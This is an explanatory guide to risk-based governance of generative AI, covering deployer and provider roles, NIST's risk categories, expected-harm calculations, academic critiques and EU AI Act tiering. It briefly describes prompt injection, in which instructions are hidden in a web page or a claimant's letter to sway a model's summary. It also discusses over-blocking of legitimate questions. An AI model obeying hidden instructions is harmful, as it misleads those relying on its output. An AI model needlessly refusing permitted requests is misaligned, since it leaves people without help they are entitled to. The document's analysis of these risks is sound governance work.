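# Risk-based governance of generative AI for developers and deployers

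## Generative AI products, the harms they can do, and who answers for them

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. It runs on a model, a very large mathematical function that a company has tuned, or trained, on huge amounts of existing material. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, firms have built such models into search engines, office software, customer service and medical record-keeping. The same model can write a birthday poem or summarise a patient's notes, and a mistake in the notes is much more serious. Risk-based governance means matching scrutiny and safeguards to how serious a mistake would be. This requires knowing who takes part in making a product and what can go wrong with it.

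### From model to user

Suppose a retailer of kitchen appliances wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about orders and returns. Training a model would cost far more than the chatbot could earn, so the retailer pays to use a large language model (a model that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next) that another company has already trained. The retailer writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to the returns policy and the order records, perhaps adds a filter against offensive replies, and puts the chatbot on its website under its own name. When a customer asks how long she has to return a toaster, the website sends her question to the model company's computers, along with the instructions and the relevant page of the policy, and then shows her the reply they send back.

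Suppose a retailer's chatbot tells a customer that they have ninety days to return an item, when the policy allows thirty. The model may have made the number up. The retailer's software may have fetched last year's policy, or the instructions may have been so loose that the model answered from general knowledge. The cause can be hard to find because neither firm has all the information. The model company knows how it trained and tested the model but has never read the returns policy, and the retailer cannot inspect the training data.

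*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) known as the Generative AI Profile, treats this opacity as a risk in itself. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests that businesses try to get the missing information by writing transparency obligations into their purchase contracts. But a small retailer has little leverage over a model company with millions of customers.

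When a company publishes its model's weights, the numerical settings that training produced, anyone can download and run the model, and more of the safety work falls on the deployer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. The paper points out that most models rented over the internet come with some built-in protection, such as filters on requests and replies. A firm that runs an open model has to assemble its own protection from a young market of tools, many of which duplicate one another or do not work together.

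### Developer, deployer, provider and user

A developer is an organisation that trains a generative model or adapts one for others to use. A deployer uses a model in a product or in its own operations. The user is the person who types the request. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops the models behind ChatGPT and also deploys ChatGPT. Some of the people with the most at stake hold none of these roles. A patient whose doctor dictates notes to an AI transcriber doesn't use the system, but bears the consequences if it writes down the wrong drug. François and colleagues criticise discussions of AI safety for concentrating on users and neglecting people in the patient's position.

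The word "provider" causes much confusion. The European Union's AI Act uses it for whoever places an AI system or model on the market, or puts a system into service, under its own name. The retailer did not train a model, and most people in the industry would call it a deployer. But under the Act it may well be a provider, because it built a chatbot and launched it under its own brand. It would then have heavier duties than a deployer, especially if the system is high-risk.

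| Party | Industry usage | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Retailer that builds a chatbot on the model and launches it under its own name | Deployer | Provider of an AI system, and usually its deployer as well |
| Retailer that buys a finished chatbot and runs it under the vendor's name | Deployer | Deployer |
| Customer asking about a toaster | User | Neither: the Act's "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use |

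The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act used "user" for the organisation that the final text calls a deployer, so commentary from that period about "users' obligations" refers to the retailer, not its customer. François and colleagues use "AI systems developers" for people who build applications on models, including other companies' models. Readers who see any of these terms in a contract or policy should check which party the writer meant.

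### What trust and safety teams did, and what has changed

In many companies, trust and safety teams decide what users may do with a product. The name "trust and safety" comes from the online marketplaces of the late 1990s, where buyers and sellers who had never met needed a reason to deal with each other. Social networks later adopted it for the work of setting rules for how a product may be used, detecting breaches and harm, and acting on them.

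Trust and safety work on a social network began with written rules on subjects such as harassment and fake cures. Jeff Dunn and Alice Hunsberger, two executives in the field, say in INSEAD Knowledge's *Navigating Trust and Safety in the World of Generative AI* that a good set of rules typically takes years and many consultations with experts, regulators and lawyers. Software then scanned what people posted, users reported what the software missed, and human moderators reviewed the doubtful cases. If a post broke a rule, the company could remove it, put a warning on it or suspend the account. The person who posted it could appeal, and the company learned from a run of successful appeals that a rule or a detector was faulty. Companies also shared hashes, short digital fingerprints of illegal files, so a photograph identified on one service could be blocked on the others. Dunn and Hunsberger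 credit hash-sharing with a "dramatic decrease" in child sexual abuse material on platforms, though they give no figures.

This routine assumes that somebody outside the company made the content. When the product itself makes it, several of the old tools become less effective. Suspending an account achieves little when an ordinary customer has asked an ordinary question and received dangerous advice. A chatbot conversation usually has only one reader, so there are no other users to report it. And because the model generates each output anew, there may be no known file to compare it with. François and colleagues found this gap when they surveyed tools for detecting child sexual abuse images. The filters, designed for social media, look for known images and miss newly generated ones.

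The work therefore shifts earlier, before anyone sees the output. Companies shape the model's behaviour in training, filter requests and replies, and test the product before release. OpenAI hired trust and safety specialists to attack ChatGPT in advance as a malicious user would, which is known as red teaming, and Dunn and Hunsberger trace the chatbot's stock refusals to that effort. But these measures can also block legitimate questions, a problem called over-blocking. A platform that wrongly removes a post can restore it on appeal, whereas a customer whose legitimate question is refused will probably just leave. A company that counts only the harmful outputs it stopped will not notice over-blocking.

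Responsible AI also deals with many of the problems that trust and safety works on. It developed largely among machine-learning researchers, who studied whether models were fair, reliable and explainable. François and colleagues describe a persistent disconnect between the two fields, which use different terms and frameworks of harm and risk and have separate organisations, training and professional cultures. As a result, methods and lessons from one field are slow to reach the other.

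"Safety" means different things to different teams, so two colleagues who agree that a chatbot is safe may have tested it for different things. For a trust and safety team, the word includes protecting users from people who want to harm them. In the engineering tradition on which François and colleagues draw, safety concerns the damage a system may do to its surroundings, and deliberate abuse comes under "security". Other AI researchers use "safety" to mean preventing accidents, or to mean alignment, which is steering a system towards particular values and goals.

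Methods are also hard to combine. The field has no standard list of harms, so a team that wants to merge two collections of harmful prompts has to relabel them, which can be expensive. Existing content filters deal mainly with English text in chatbots. François and colleagues document these gaps well because they reviewed the available tools one by one. Their claim that the professions work in silos is plausible, but it rests on participants' experience rather than measurement.

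### Misuse, error and accumulation

François and colleagues also note that people use "hazard", "harm" and "risk" interchangeably. A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a model's tendency to invent numbers. A harm is damage that has happened, such as the refund the customer lost because she kept her toaster for sixty days. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, which here means how often the chatbot invents a deadline and how much customers lose as a result.

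Some harm comes from misuse, where a person sets out to do damage. François and colleagues compare a system built for harmful ends to a weapon, and a general-purpose system to a hammer, a useful tool that someone can still use to hurt another person. A user's intent is hard to infer from a request and can change during a conversation. They therefore also consider the user's ability, and distinguish a novice who gains a skill from the system from an expert who already had it.

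Generative AI can cause harm without anyone intending it. Hospitals have adopted speech-to-text tools to record consultations, and researchers found invented material in the records, including racial commentary, violent rhetoric and treatments that nobody had given. François and colleagues class such cases as "inappropriate deployments" when an immature system is put into use or people misunderstand what it can do, and they hold both the builder and the user responsible. In their view, the debate over open models has focused on malicious actors and overlooked careless use and well-meaning developers, which account for many of the most pressing risks today.

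Other harm builds up across many uses, each of which may look minor. NIST warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so fail in the same way at the same time. If fifty employers have built their screening tools on a model that misjudges an unusual CV, the applicant may be rejected by all fifty rather than just one, and each employer will see a single unremarkable rejection in its records. No deployer can find this harm by checking only its own product.

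One event can involve more than one of these kinds of harm. When somebody circulated a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon, the stock market briefly fell. That harm was sudden and had a culprit, but a steady supply of such images does slower damage, because people stop trusting genuine ones.

Deciding whether a harm has occurred requires a baseline for comparison. If a chatbot serves English speakers very well and speakers of a minority language only fairly well, it may have harmed the second group or only helped them less, depending on the baseline. NIST acknowledges that people will disagree, and uses only examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without an AI system. Those examples are clear, but deployers will have to judge many cases that are less clear.

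### NIST's twelve risks

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, breaks these broad kinds of harm into twelve categories of risk that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST notes in a footnote that these could be grouped under malfunction, misuse and wider societal risk.

| Risk | In plain words | NIST's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
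| Confabulation | Confident falsehoods, often called hallucinations: a summary of a patient's records includes an illness the patient never had | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement and hatred, and advice to commit crimes or self-harm | Malfunction |
| Data privacy | Leaking personal information, or working it out: a model infers someone's illness from scattered remarks that never name it | All three |
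| Environmental impacts | The energy and other resources that training and running models consume | Societal |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse results for some groups, or outputs that are too much alike: an image generator asked for judges draws too few women | Malfunction |
| Human-AI configuration | People relating badly to the system, through blind trust, needless distrust or emotional attachment: a tired clerk approves every draft unread | Misuse |
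| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, whether by accident or in an organised campaign | Misuse |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and new openings for attack: someone hides instructions in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page follows them | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets | Societal |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent | Misuse |
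| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from outside suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace, like the training data behind the retailer's chatbot | Malfunction |

The risks on the list overlap, so it works better as a checklist than as a set of separate categories. The toaster answer is a confabulation if the model invented the number, may be a value-chain problem if the retailer cannot learn how the model behaves, and involves human-AI configuration when the customer believes it. The grouping of the risks is even less reliable. NIST puts human-AI configuration under misuse "by humans (or malicious use)", but a doctor who trusts a fluent and mistaken summary is not misusing anything. According to the entry on dangerous content, people in distress confide in chatbots and react badly to unhelpful replies, so a refusal is not automatically the safe answer.

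NIST intends the profile for voluntary use. It had not replaced the July 2024 text by mid-2026, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The parent document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction names only the parent framework, but the profile's categories of information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts cover similar topics, so a new edition of the profile would probably change them.

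Parts of the profile are now dated. It judged that language models gave would-be makers of biological weapons little help beyond what a search engine offered, but that judgement applied to the models of the time, which today's far surpass. It also left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, and none of its categories directly covers an AI agent that takes actions nobody asked for. By November 2026 NIST had begun to address that problem. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) names "unintended actions" alongside misuse and malfunction as sources of harm. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use for AI. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now.) The bulletin also lists work still to do, including clarifying the responsibilities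 of model developers, deployers and users.

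## What "risk-based" means and the argument for it

NIST's twelve categories list what can go wrong, but no company can guard against all of them equally in every product. A risk-based approach therefore accepts some harm. Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues explain in a study of British regulation that such approaches try to limit only the harms that exceed an acceptable level. A company using this approach needs a way to measure risk and someone who can decide how much is acceptable.

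### Likelihood times severity

The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act also defines risk by likelihood and severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose the appliance retailer's chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a year and gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs the customer $20 on average. A welfare office uses the same model to summarise the files behind 500 benefit decisions a year. It also gets 1% wrong, but each error, if nobody catches it, costs an applicant $50,000 in lost support.

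| | Retail chatbot | Benefit tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 200,000 | 500 |
| Errors a year, at 1% | 2,000 | 5 |
| Average harm per error | $20 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm a year | $40,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected harm per use | $0.20 | $500 |

A test that measured only the model's error rate would give both products the same mark. The difference in risk comes from the use: how many people depend on the answers, and what they stand to lose. (Developers do control some dangers that no deployer can reach, and people still dispute whether rules should bear mainly on models or on uses.)

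In the welfare office, the hazard is a model that misreads files, and the harm is an applicant's lost income. If a caseworker catches four errors out of five, the expected harm falls from $250,000 a year (the risk before safeguards) to $50,000 (the residual risk). The office needs both figures because a manager who saw only the $50,000 might decide that the tool was fairly safe and cut the checking time that had reduced the risk.

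Reducing a hazard does not always reduce harm. If the developer halves the model's error rate but the caseworkers stop checking because they now see few mistakes, the expected harm rises from $50,000 to $125,000. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University criticises AI governance for treating hazards one component at a time. It compares this approach to the response to Hurricane Katrina, which focused on the broken levee and led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weakened public services and other deteriorating infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

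### What the multiplication leaves out

Money repairs some harms better than others. The retailer can refund $20 and apologise. An applicant who wrongly loses her benefit in March and wins it back in November may have lost her flat in between, and she cannot recover it with the back payment.

The total also doesn't show who bears the loss. The office's five errors might all affect applicants whose papers are in a language the model reads badly. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the law professor Margot Kaminski (2023) points out that risk analysis deals in aggregates and tends to obscure individual differences. Its benchmark has typically been the average white man, so it can overlook harm to anyone who differs from him.

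Expected harm also depends on the number of people exposed. If the chatbot became ten times as popular, its expected harm would reach $400,000 and exceed the benefit tool's, although no individual customer would be worse off than before. By this calculation, 20,000 small annoyances outweigh five families without an income. Whether they should is a moral question, and people may reasonably want to debate it before relying on the result.

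Rare disasters are the hardest risks to estimate. Kaminski warns that complex systems tend to produce many tiny events and a few very large ones, which nobody can predict precisely. Suppose one chatbot conversation in two million leads to a fatal kitchen fire, and the death counts as a $10 million harm. That adds $1 million a year to the chatbot's total and makes it much riskier than the benefit tool. If the true rate is one in twenty million, it adds only $100,000, and the benefit tool is riskier again. The retailer can hardly tell which rate is right, because at either rate most years would pass without a fatal fire.

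The product of likelihood and severity is still a useful first estimate of risk. Alongside it, an assessor should record whether the harm is reversible, who would suffer it, how many people are exposed and what the worst plausible outcome is.

### Rules, rights, precaution and cost-benefit analysis

Uniform rules impose the same duties on every system. If the law required an outside audit of all AI products, nobody would need to argue about which ones were risky, and inspectors could easily check compliance. But the retailer would have to pay for an audit to prevent 20 cents of harm per conversation, and might drop the chatbot instead.

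A rights-based approach starts from what each person is owed. The benefit applicant has a right to contest the decision, whether the tool is wrong once in a hundred cases or once in ten thousand. Laws can combine this with attention to risk. Kaminski's example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people individual rights and also requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment for high-risk data processing.

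The precautionary principle has no agreed definition, but its core is that governments should try to prevent serious harm without waiting for proof of the danger. In 1958 the US Congress adopted the Delaney Clause, which in effect banned any food additive that research had shown might cause cancer, however small the dose. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* recounts a 1980 case in which the Supreme Court took a different approach. The workplace safety agency had tried to cut exposure to carcinogens as far as technology allowed. The court struck down its limit on benzene, ruling that the agency first had to find that benzene posed a significant risk. Kaminski counts precaution as a form of risk regulation, though many writers treat the two as opposites. Kaminski's example is American drug approval, which keeps a medicine off the market until its maker has shown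 that it is safe enough.

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge whether a use is worth having. If the benefit tool gets 500 families their money three months sooner, the gain may exceed $250,000 and the tool may pass. It would still be a high-risk use and need close scrutiny, because its overall benefit does not help the five people it fails.

Even people who favour "risk regulation" may want different things from it. Kaminski identifies at least four models:

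- measuring harms and setting them against costs, as American agencies have done since the 1960s to 1980s;
- publishing assessments so that the public can debate a project, as US environmental law requires;
- directing inspectors to the riskiest firms or activities, a British approach from which she traces the draft AI Act;
- managing risk inside a company, the model behind NIST's framework.

An "impact assessment" is a public document in the environmental model but often a confidential one in the corporate model. Some complaints that companies keep their AI assessments secret come from people who wanted the environmental kind.

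### The argument and its premises

The case for the risk-based approach runs as follows.

1. Nobody has the time, money and expertise to examine every use closely.
2. Uses differ greatly in risk.
3. People can tell the difference early enough to act on it.
4. People can scale safeguards to the risk.
5. Scrutiny should therefore follow risk.

Inspectors are scarce. When Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, studied England's Care Quality Commission (CQC), it had about 1,400 inspectors for 30,261 health and social care providers at 49,528 locations. The OECD's *Risk and Regulatory Policy* adds that removing every risk would be impossible and would not always serve citizens' interests. But some scarcity is a choice. The British government was reportedly considering cuts of up to 40% to the health inspectorates' funding at the time, and an AI company decides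 for itself how many reviewers to employ. Kolt (2024) argues that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it does, so they have reason to employ too few. Scarcity therefore justifies ranking the uses of AI, but it doesn't show that the budget for examining them is large enough.

The claim that uses differ greatly also looks sound. In the example, one use of the benefit tool carries 2,500 times the expected harm of one chatbot conversation. But targeting works less well when problems are widespread. *Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016) reports that over two years inspectors rated more than 80% of the acute hospital trusts they visited as "inadequate" or in need of improvement. A trust runs one or more hospitals for the National Health Service (NHS). Targeting a few bad trusts would not have solved that problem. A similar problem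 could arise in AI if many products shared a seriously flawed model.

The argument's weakest premise is that people can recognise risk early. England's Care Quality Commission gave each hospital trust a risk score, based on about 150 indicators such as death rates and waiting times, and Griffiths and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 103 later inspections. Inspectors found poor performance in 39 of the 50 inspections of "high-risk" trusts (78%) and 43 of the 53 inspections of "low-risk" trusts (81%). The scores sorted trusts correctly 47.6% of the time, while calling every trust high-risk would have been right about 80% of the time.

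A deployer usually has an easier task than the CQC, which was trying to infer the quality of huge organisations from data that arrived months late. A company generally knows before launch whether its product will answer questions about toasters or about benefits. That makes a rough sorting by risk plausible, though even this can fail. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) saw several practitioners misclassify systems because they misread the AI Act's terms. When the risk is unknown, it helps to distinguish between reducing the risk and reducing uncertainty about its size, as Paoli and Wiles (2015) do. A month's trial on old case files would cheaply reduce the uncertainty without affecting applicants.

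Scaling safeguards to risk proved hard in English healthcare. The Care Quality Commission had the power to move from advice to fines, prosecution and closure, but a fine takes money from a hospital that may already be short of it, and a region cannot easily close its only hospital. Deployers of AI have more usable options, including adding a human check, narrowing the range of topics, delaying the launch or building in an off switch. Legal tiers create a different problem, which Kaminski calls a "cliff effect". Two nearly identical products face very different burdens if they fall on opposite sides of a fixed line where heavy duties begin.

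Even if all four premises hold, scrutiny should go where it will reduce the most harm, which is not always where the risk is greatest. If a day's work on the retailer's chatbot's returns policy would prevent $30,000 of harm, and a month of extra review of the benefit tool would prevent $10,000, the day on the chatbot is the better use of time. The ranking of risks also depends on whose objectives are used. Baldwin and Black (2016) describe the core idea as focusing on the most serious risks that regulators face in achieving their objectives. A company that copied this with its reputation as the objective might worry more about a rude joke that spreads online than about a wrongly refused benefit that nobody reports.

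### Kaminski's critique

Kaminski accepts much of the argument and has made parts of it herself. Waiting for injured people to sue works badly with AI because the systems are opaque, experts are expensive and the cause of a harm is hard to prove. A benefit applicant may not know that a model summarised her file. Kaminski objects to the "policy baggage" that comes with choosing to treat harms as risks.

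She argues that risk regulation tends to focus on how to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom on whether they should use it at all. Her example is NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Researchers have found biases in such tools, and there is no scientific evidence that the monitoring programmes behind them reduce overdose deaths, yet few critics seriously propose ending the programmes. The reply is that a risk-based system can ban the uses that pose the most risk, as the AI Act does. Inside a company, that reply holds only if the people who assess a product have the power to reject it.

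Kaminski also argues that risk regulation handles countable harms best and struggles with harms to dignity, autonomy or fairness. Assessors can describe such harms in words, and she acknowledges that some risk regulation is qualitative. But this only partly solves the problem, because a harm with a dollar figure is likely to get more attention than one described in words.

Political choices can also look technical when they are expressed as numbers. When American regulators used animal studies to set limits on carcinogens, they applied a factor of one hundred to convert the results to humans. Kaminski treats that factor as a policy decision. The $50,000 in the benefit example is one too, because somebody had to decide what a family's lost support is worth. Other approaches also have this problem, since a rights-based law needs someone to decide what counts as discrimination. The best remedy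 is to publish the assumptions with the names of those who chose them, but companies often resist that.

Kaminski's most practical objection is about redress. A risk assessment does not compensate the people a product harms. Without lawsuits or appeals, regulators also lose a source of information about what is going wrong. These are strong reasons to keep liability and appeals alongside risk regulation. Kaminski still thinks risk regulation may be "a good-enough fit" for AI in many ways, provided that lawmakers correct for its blind spots.

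### Rothstein's structural problems

Henry Rothstein has studied the defects of risk-based regulation for two decades. *The risks of risk-based regulation* (Rothstein, Irving and colleagues, 2006) drew on environmental policy. A 2016 paper by Beaussier, Rothstein and two others examined healthcare, using policy documents and interviews with 15 senior people. It found problems that start before anyone calculates a risk.

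A regulator must first know what it is protecting. Over twenty years the Department of Health redefined healthcare quality four times, so the Care Quality Commission and its predecessors had to keep redesigning their systems. An AI company that wants its chatbot to be safe, helpful and inclusive has a similar problem if it never says which aim takes priority when they conflict.

People may also refuse to admit they are accepting a risk. The NHS has a list of "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, and recorded 111 of them in 2009. These events are officially unacceptable, but the health service tolerates them in practice because the only sure way to prevent them would be to stop operating.

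Knowing about a risk does not guarantee action. A senior civil servant told the researchers that earlier reports had identified the failures at Mid-Staffordshire, a trust that became notorious for poor care, "but nobody really reacted". Governments may also stop accepting a risk once it causes visible harm. The Environment Agency had ranked England's flood defences by risk, but during the televised floods of 2014 the prime minister said that "money is no object" and found another £20 million for local schemes that had failed the agency's cost-benefit test.

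These findings show how easily risk-based regulation fails, but they do not show that another method would have done better. Beaussier and colleagues did not compare it with a uniform regime, and their interviews give little reason to expect much from one. An official said that inspectors present 1% of the time would be very lucky to notice intermittently bad care. The researchers also say the risk-based approach has worked better in workplace safety, because employers and workers both benefit from agreeing how to trade safety against cost. They conclude that risk-based regulation needs clear goals, reliable assessment, usable sanctions and tolerance of the harms that people agreed to accept. A company can meet some of these conditions more easily than the NHS, since it can set a goal for each product and withdraw any product that fails. But it will seldom have comparable data, and the public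 is unlikely to forgive it more readily.

### Rights and trade-offs

Risk analysis can justify serious harm to a few people if many others benefit greatly. If the benefit tool speeds up 495 decisions and ruins five, a calculation may still favour using it. Defenders of rights reply that each applicant is owed a fair decision, and that other people's convenience cannot make up for the lack of one. Courts sometimes take this view, as when the European Court of Justice stopped insurers from charging male and female drivers different premiums, even though the two groups had different accident rates.

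The best response is to treat rights as limits and to rank risks only within them. Some uses are then forbidden whatever their benefits. For the rest, a right to a fair decision means that the applicant can learn the reasons, challenge them and have a mistake corrected. It does not guarantee an infallible decision, which no human office could provide either. The office can still use likelihood and severity to decide where to look first for breaches.

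This works well for rights with clear boundaries, but less well for privacy or equal treatment, where a breach may be a matter of degree. If the tool is wrong for 1% of native speakers and 1.3% of non-native speakers, somebody has to decide whether the gap is tolerable.

### Who decides what residual risk is acceptable

The AI Act requires that the residual risk from each hazard of a high-risk system, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*). This wording does not specify who decides, but Article 9 makes risk management the provider's duty, so the provider judges first and an authority may later disagree.

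The AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The Commission's original draft required more. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the draft's approach to acceptability unworkable and argued that reasonableness and cost should count. The final wording is less strict, but the test in Article 9(5) still does not mention cost.

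The choice of standard can change the outcome. Suppose a $300,000 redesign would lower the benefit tool's residual risk from $50,000 a year to $40,000. On a literal reading of "technically feasible", the provider should pay for it. British workplace law requires protection only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing the remaining risk against the cost, time and effort of reducing it. An employer under that standard would have a good case for declining the redesign. A rule as strict as the Delaney Clause would prohibit both versions of the tool.

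Outside the Act's high-risk rules, the company often makes the decision. NIST's framework leaves the thresholds to others. Some scholars think this is the only realistic arrangement, because companies have expertise that regulators mostly lack. The Knight essay counters that companies lack independence, represent few people beyond their economic stakeholders and may filter out the warnings that regulation is meant to reveal. It recommends including outsiders with relevant expertise in decisions about where and how to reduce risk.

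One workable division is for legislators to set the outer limits, including bans and rights, and for companies to judge the risks that remain. The person who accepts a risk for a company should not have a bonus that depends on the launch. The written decision should describe the risk in terms that an applicant would recognise. A "residual risk of $50,000 a year" means that about one person a year will wrongly lose their support, and whoever signs the decision should also say how that person can get the support back.

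## How uses are sorted into tiers

Before judging whether a residual risk is acceptable, organisations have to decide how closely to examine the use, usually by assigning it a tier. To choose the tier, they look the use up in a list, score it with a questionnaire, or ask what effect its output has on people. Each method works only if the description of the use is accurate.

### Describing a use

A description should cover the system's purpose, its users, the people it affects, its inputs and outputs, and its autonomy (how much it does before a person steps in). For example, a hypothetical health insurer in the EU has built four tools on the same language model.

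| | Drafting assistant | Customer chatbot | Claims summariser | Pricing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Draft letters and reports | Answer questions about cover and forms | Condense a claimant's file | Set the premium for a new health policy |
| Users | Office staff | Customers | Claims handlers | Underwriters |
| People affected | Recipients of the letters | Customers and their families | Claimants | Applicants |
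| Inputs | Staff notes | Questions, policy documents | Medical records, invoices, letters | Application forms, doctors' letters |
| Output | Draft text | Answers | A one-page summary | A premium and any exclusions |
| Autonomy | An employee edits and sends | Replies with no review | A handler decides the claim | Sets the price; an underwriter checks unusual cases |

The row for people affected is the easiest to get wrong. Only the insurer's own staff use the claims summariser, so a hasty description would call it an internal tool. But a claimant may lose the money for an operation because of something the summary left out. (General-purpose models and agents are harder to describe, because they have no single use.)

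### Deriving risks from the description

Many organisations have published catalogues of AI risks, and many researchers have built tests that measure how often a model produces undesirable output, such as abusive text. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, point out that neither identifies which risks matter for a company's own use. For example, invented facts are a serious problem in a summary of search results but may not matter when a novelist is brainstorming.

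The four researchers, who work at IBM, divide a system into parts that can each bring risks: the area of activity (such as hiring), the specific problem to solve, the context, the training data, the model and the prompt. They call the area of activity the "use case", a much broader meaning than usual. Dividing a system this way lets a company reuse its work. The insurer needs to study its language model's tendency to invent facts only once, and can then consider how that tendency would affect each of the four tools.

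To get from a description to a list of risks, Piorkowski and colleagues took five risks from IBM's catalogue and asked a panel of five AI risk researchers, one of them an author of the paper, when each risk might arise. The panel produced fourteen conditions. One was that a malicious user who can prompt the model may be able to manipulate its output, an attack known as prompt injection. The researchers turned the conditions into questions and sorted them into three questionnaires. A product owner answers the first when defining the use, a data scientist answers the second when the company acquires a model, and someone answers the third once the use and the model are settled.

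Their example is a question-answering chatbot in a tourist attraction's visitor centre. The product owner reports that visitors will type in their own text, that some could be malicious, and that those people would see the replies. Together, these answers trigger a flag for prompt injection as a potential risk. The data scientist then looks for evidence that the model's makers screened the training data for hateful content. If the documentation has none, the researchers would flag toxic output too, though they leave that choice to the company. The third questionnaire covers whether the model's licence permits the use. Reviewers then decide which flags are relevant, using open-ended answers about the problem, the users and the people affected.

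The insurer's chatbot would get the same flag for prompt injection, but the claims summariser might not. The questionnaire asks whether malicious outsiders could be among the model's users, and it defines users as those who use the model's output, so the literal answer for the summariser is no. Yet claimants write some of the documents in the file, and one of them could hide an instruction in a letter telling the model to describe the claim as fully justified. An assessor who checked who wrote the inputs would catch this.

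The paper illustrates a method but does not test it on practitioners. It covers five risks and excludes those that do not belong to a single component, such as effects on jobs or the environment. It also does not explain how to rank the remaining risks, which tiers are meant to do.

### The EU's list: banned and high-risk uses

The EU AI Act assigns tiers mainly by listing uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none) and shows them as a pyramid. A provider works through a series of separate questions and can have duties under several of them for the same system, although the pyramid suggests that each system sits on one level.

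The provider starts with Article 5, which bans nine practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime;
- scraping images of faces to build recognition databases;
- recognising emotions at work or in education;
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics;
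- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement;
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Several items on this list have exceptions. None of the insurer's four tools resembles anything on it, but software that inferred claims handlers' moods from their voices probably would.

The last ban, added to the Act by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider may not market a system made for this purpose. It also may not market one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images without much technical modification, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. An ordinary image generator could therefore become illegal to sell if its provider removed the filters.

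The law's text, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, gives two routes into the next tier, high-risk. Under the first, which is for products, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that must be assessed by an outside body under the EU laws in Annex I. Software that helps to steer a surgical robot is a typical case. The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so a feature that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved machinery to separate rules.

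The other route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system qualifies only if its intended purpose includes one of the specific uses listed under these areas, though it can have other purposes as well. The insurer's pricing tool is high-risk because the annex lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance under essential services.

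The claims summariser is not high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, and the Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May. The Commission reasons that claims software checks whether a claim is valid and how much to pay, which is different from assessing or pricing a risk. It concedes that the result may affect how much the customer benefits from the insurance. Motor and home insurance also fall outside the high-risk category. A list of high-risk uses is quick to apply, but it can leave out a use as serious as one it includes. For example, a tool that raises an applicant's health premium by €10 a month is high-risk, but a tool that helps to refuse a €30,000 operation is not.

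*EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) presents the opposite complaint from the Actuarial Association of Europe, which fears that the draft would cover standard insurance methods such as mortality tables and simple statistical formulas. The association wants the Commission to confirm that these transparent techniques are not AI. The request is reasonable for a table that any actuary can check by hand, but a simple formula can price an applicant out of insurance just as a complex one can.

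The actuaries also want classification to depend on a system's autonomy and on human oversight, rather than on the line of business. The European Commission argues in its draft that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so it cannot by itself change the tier. The Commission's argument is stronger. Human review is one of the safeguards that the high-risk tier requires, and if promising it were enough to leave the tier, nobody would have to show that it worked. But the actuaries are right that the list misses a difference in risk between a tool that sets every price alone and one whose prices an actuary approves.

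### The exemption and the exception for profiling

Some systems on the Annex III list do very little. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that meets any one of four conditions, which the draft guidelines illustrate:

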